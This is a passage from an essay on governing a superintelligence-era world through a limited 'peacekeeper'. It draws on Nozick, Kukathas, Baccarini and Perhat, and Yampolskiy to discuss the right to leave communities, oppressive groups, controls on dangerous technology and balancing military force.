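The same history also gives reason for doubt, because ordinary people with guns gained influence by being able to hurt their rulers, and encryption gives them no such power. Strong boundaries also protect any cruelty that happens behind them. And a community that supplies all its own needs gives up the protection of trade, since its attackers wouldn't lose a valuable trading partner.

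Communities would also need AI that shares their priorities. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested how 1,649 people in the United States and 23 AI models chose between safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Autonomy came first for 19 per cent of the people but for none of the models. The study measured the models' default behaviour, which a community might be able to change. However, a community that rents its AI can change it only as far as the supplier allows.

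### A separate world for each person

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes almost complete separation. He argues that a superintelligence cannot satisfy everyone because people want incompatible things, so he would give each person a simulated universe that continually adjusts to their wishes. A user could be a king, a slave or a selfish person in a generous world. The other inhabitants could be characters without consciousness, so a violent user would hurt nobody. Two people could share a universe if they agreed on its values, and "divorce" if they stopped agreeing.

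People who each live alone in a simulated universe can't fight or get in each other's way. But somebody has to run the computers, and Yampolskiy acknowledges that a superintelligence would have to divide resources between the simulations. He also acknowledges that users might try to sabotage other universes or the physical world. The superintelligence would control everything its users saw and heard, which is more power than any dictator has had. The users would have almost unlimited freedom from interference but no freedom from domination, and self-government would mean little in a universe with one citizen.

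He also suggests making users forget that they live in a simulation, so that they don't come to feel that nothing outside their own minds is real. Someone who has forgotten the outside world can't ask to return to it, so this would destroy the right to leave. Users would also lose the company of real people, because a friend designed to like them hasn't chosen them, and a child who feels nothing doesn't need their care. Yampolskiy calls his proposal strictly better for everyone except people who want others to be worse off, but he overlooks people who want real company. A limited peacekeeper could still let adults enter such worlds, as long as they remembered how to get out.

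### The powers a limited peacekeeper needs

Even a peacekeeper that left communities alone as much as possible would need four powers, and each could grow.

| Power | Minimum needed | How it could grow |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping attacks between communities | Early warning and enough force to defeat an attacker | "Attack" comes to include propaganda or offensive ideas |
| Guarding the right to leave | A safe way to ask for help and a route out | Supervision of schools, families and debts |
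| Controlling the most dangerous technology | Checks on a short list of materials, machines and AI systems | The list comes to include ordinary computers and laboratories |
| Settling disputes over land and resources | A court that can enforce its rulings | Taxation, rationing and economic planning |

These powers could grow even if everyone meant well. Nozick asks what should happen when someone wants to leave a community after committing a crime, or after it has paid for their training in return for a promise to work there. Murderers could escape punishment by moving if the peacekeeper always sided with the person leaving, but if it always sided with the community, a tyrant could keep every dissenter from leaving by accusing them of theft. The peacekeeper therefore has to judge individual cases, examining evidence and deciding which local laws to respect.

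Suppose each of the four powers has an independent 5 per cent chance of growing in any year and never shrinks. The chance that at least one will have grown after 20 years is then 98 per cent. If requiring the consent of three-quarters of the communities for every extension cut the yearly chance for each power to 0.5 per cent, the 20-year chance would fall to 33 per cent. Giving the powers to separate bodies would also help, so that the office that helps people leave does not command the weapons.

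### An island that bans monitoring and wants a superintelligence

A hypothetical island has 20,000 residents who moved there to escape surveillance. Their law bans all monitoring, and they want to build a superintelligence that will do whatever any of them asks.

The ban on monitoring gives the peacekeeper a reason to act mainly because the superintelligence would give the islanders the means to kill large numbers of outsiders. The freedom to change communities protects people from oppression, but it would also let would-be mass killers move to the island, which would attract them by offering unlimited help and complete privacy. If the world has 8,000 such people, as in the earlier example, a random group of 20,000 people has only a 2 per cent chance of including one. If one in a thousand of these would-be killers moved to the island, it would have eight.

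The islanders could offer to seal the island so that no machine, germ or message could get out. But a person who left could still remember the design of a weapon. So a complete seal would also have to keep people in, but the peacekeeper is supposed to guarantee that they can leave.

The islanders can fairly say that they have threatened nobody, so the peacekeeper needs a principle broader than a ban on attacks and threats, such as a rule that no community may impose a serious risk of mass death on others without their consent. The rule has to be limited to serious risks because almost everything people do imposes some risk on somebody.

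Under this principle, the peacekeeper may forbid an unrestricted system. It may demand that the island's AI be unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or attack computers elsewhere, and that inspectors be able to confirm this. It may count the island's advanced chips and screen its DNA orders, using methods that reveal little else. It must not put cameras in homes, read people's conversations with the AI or stop the AI from discussing drugs or religion. If nobody can yet build a superintelligence that reliably keeps within such limits, the islanders have to wait, and so does everyone else, including the peacekeeper, which could otherwise become a guardian.

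This compromise works only if inspectors can find a superintelligence without searching homes. If it needs a large data centre, they can visit one building. But if it can run on a laptop, the island must either give up its ban on monitoring or leave everyone else exposed.

The islanders lose some non-interference under these rules, but the victims of a plague would lose far more. Non-domination is a reason to limit both the islanders and the peacekeeper. An unrestricted superintelligence would give the islanders unchecked power over outsiders, and a peacekeeper that could ban anything it called dangerous would have unchecked power over the islanders. The rules should therefore be specific and public where possible, and the islanders should be able to challenge them in an independent court. Self-government entitles the islanders to run their own lives and to share in writing the peacekeeper's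 rules. But even if they voted unanimously for something that endangered billions of outsiders, those outsiders would not have consented.

### People who cannot really leave

A right to leave may be useless to someone who has no money or has never heard of anywhere else. In a passage quoted in Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), Kukathas accepts that leaving can be extremely costly but says, "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom." His example is Fatima, a wife and mother in a traditional village. She has never rejected her life there, so he considers her free even if she doesn't know she could leave.

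Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, answer with the case of Meliha, who hates her life in a similar community but does not know that alternatives exist. Even if she learned of them, she might not survive the journey or cope in a society nobody had prepared her for. They conclude that people need information and skills as well as permission to leave. Fagan, in *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights*, adds that people also need resources and a community willing to accept them.

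Kukathas replies that every choice involves giving something up. An employer who raises your wages gives you more to lose by quitting but does you no wrong. Baccarini and Perhat respond that Meliha's prospects are miserable because of her community's deliberate policies. Their argument is better, because a pay rise makes staying better, whereas keeping Meliha ignorant makes leaving worse.

Children are in a weaker position still, since they never chose their community. Nozick says that they must somehow learn about the alternatives, but recognises that their parents may want to hide some of these from them, such as a nearby community with great sexual freedom. AI could teach children the language and skills they would need elsewhere, but it could also raise them so skilfully that they never want to leave. Nozick's fantasy has a similar problem, because you could imagine a world whose inhabitants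 want above all to be your slaves. He forbids people to imagine such worlds, but a real peacekeeper would have to supervise how communities use AI on children.

At a minimum, the peacekeeper could guarantee every teenager a private conversation with an outsider, enough education to live elsewhere, and a place to go. Some religious communities would see this as an attack on their way of life. But if the peacekeeper justifies tolerating those communities by saying that people have the right to leave, it has to make sure that they can.

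Adults may also want to stay in a community that has changed around them. Moving is hard for someone who has lived there for decades and has all their friends nearby. Nozick suggests that people joining a community could sign contracts entitling them to compensation if it changes in specified ways. They could use the money to leave. These contracts wouldn't help people born there, who had no chance to negotiate.

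### Communities that oppress their members

A community could keep slaves without threatening its neighbours, so there could be peace in the narrow sense while many people had no freedom. Kukathas admits, in a passage Baccarini and Perhat quote, that his liberal order could include female genital mutilation and the physical oppression of women. He accepts this because he distrusts any authority strong enough to stop it. He also warns that the most libertarian constitution the world has known, evidently the American one, coexisted with slavery. But the federal government eventually abolished slavery, which the southern states had gone to war to keep.

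Kukathas's theory also prohibits slavery and physical coercion, according to Baccarini and Perhat. Someone has to enforce those prohibitions. The peacekeeper could stop a short list of acts everywhere, such as murder, mutilation, slavery and imprisoning people who want to leave. This would still require a court with the final word, which Kukathas opposes. But a court that judged only those acts would have much less room to impose its own views than one that enforced liberty in general.

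Baccarini and Perhat would go further and keep a liberal state that guarantees basic rights and opportunities for everyone. This would protect people like Meliha better, but Baccarini and Perhat accept that it would also prevent some groups from living entirely by their beliefs. They find the philosopher Michael Otsuka's egalitarian archipelago, which has a more substantial right to leave, more promising than Kukathas's version but too unstable.

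### Unequal resources and a monopoly of force

Wolff objects in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia* that a minimal state with a pure free market would be more of a nightmare than a dream for many old, sick and poor people. Superintelligence could extend this problem to nearly everyone. In the world Nozick imagines, communities compete for members because of what each person contributes. If machines do the work and someone's contribution falls from 10 to 0.1, no community has a reason to offer them more than 0.1. People might still be welcome for their company, but the machines' owners could choose whom to welcome.

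One remedy is to give everyone an equal share of the income from land, energy and computing, which they would keep when they moved. This would pay for leaving and make newcomers less of a burden. But the peacekeeper or another common body would have to collect and distribute the money, which would give it the power to tax.

The peacekeeper would also have the strongest forces, and perhaps nobody could stop it from using them to rule. *Cultural Diversity and Liberal Society* (Ratnapala, 2005) draws on Nozick to argue that large societies without a state are unstable, because a minimal state can arise from anarchy even if no one intends it. If so, people cannot avoid concentrated force by refusing to create a peacekeeper. The state that arises may not stay minimal, so they have reason to design its limits in advance.

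The peacekeeper could be stronger than any likely attacker but weaker than the communities combined. Suppose there are 100 communities, each with one unit of military strength, and the peacekeeper has 30. It could defeat any alliance of up to 29 communities, but 31 acting together could defeat it. It could stop most wars but could not rule against the will of a large minority. However, it could not stop a war between two alliances of 50, and its opponents would have to trust each other enough to act together. The balance would also fail if one side had a superintelligence or a weapon that could defeat any number of opponents, so the limits on the most dangerous technology must also apply to the peacekeeper.
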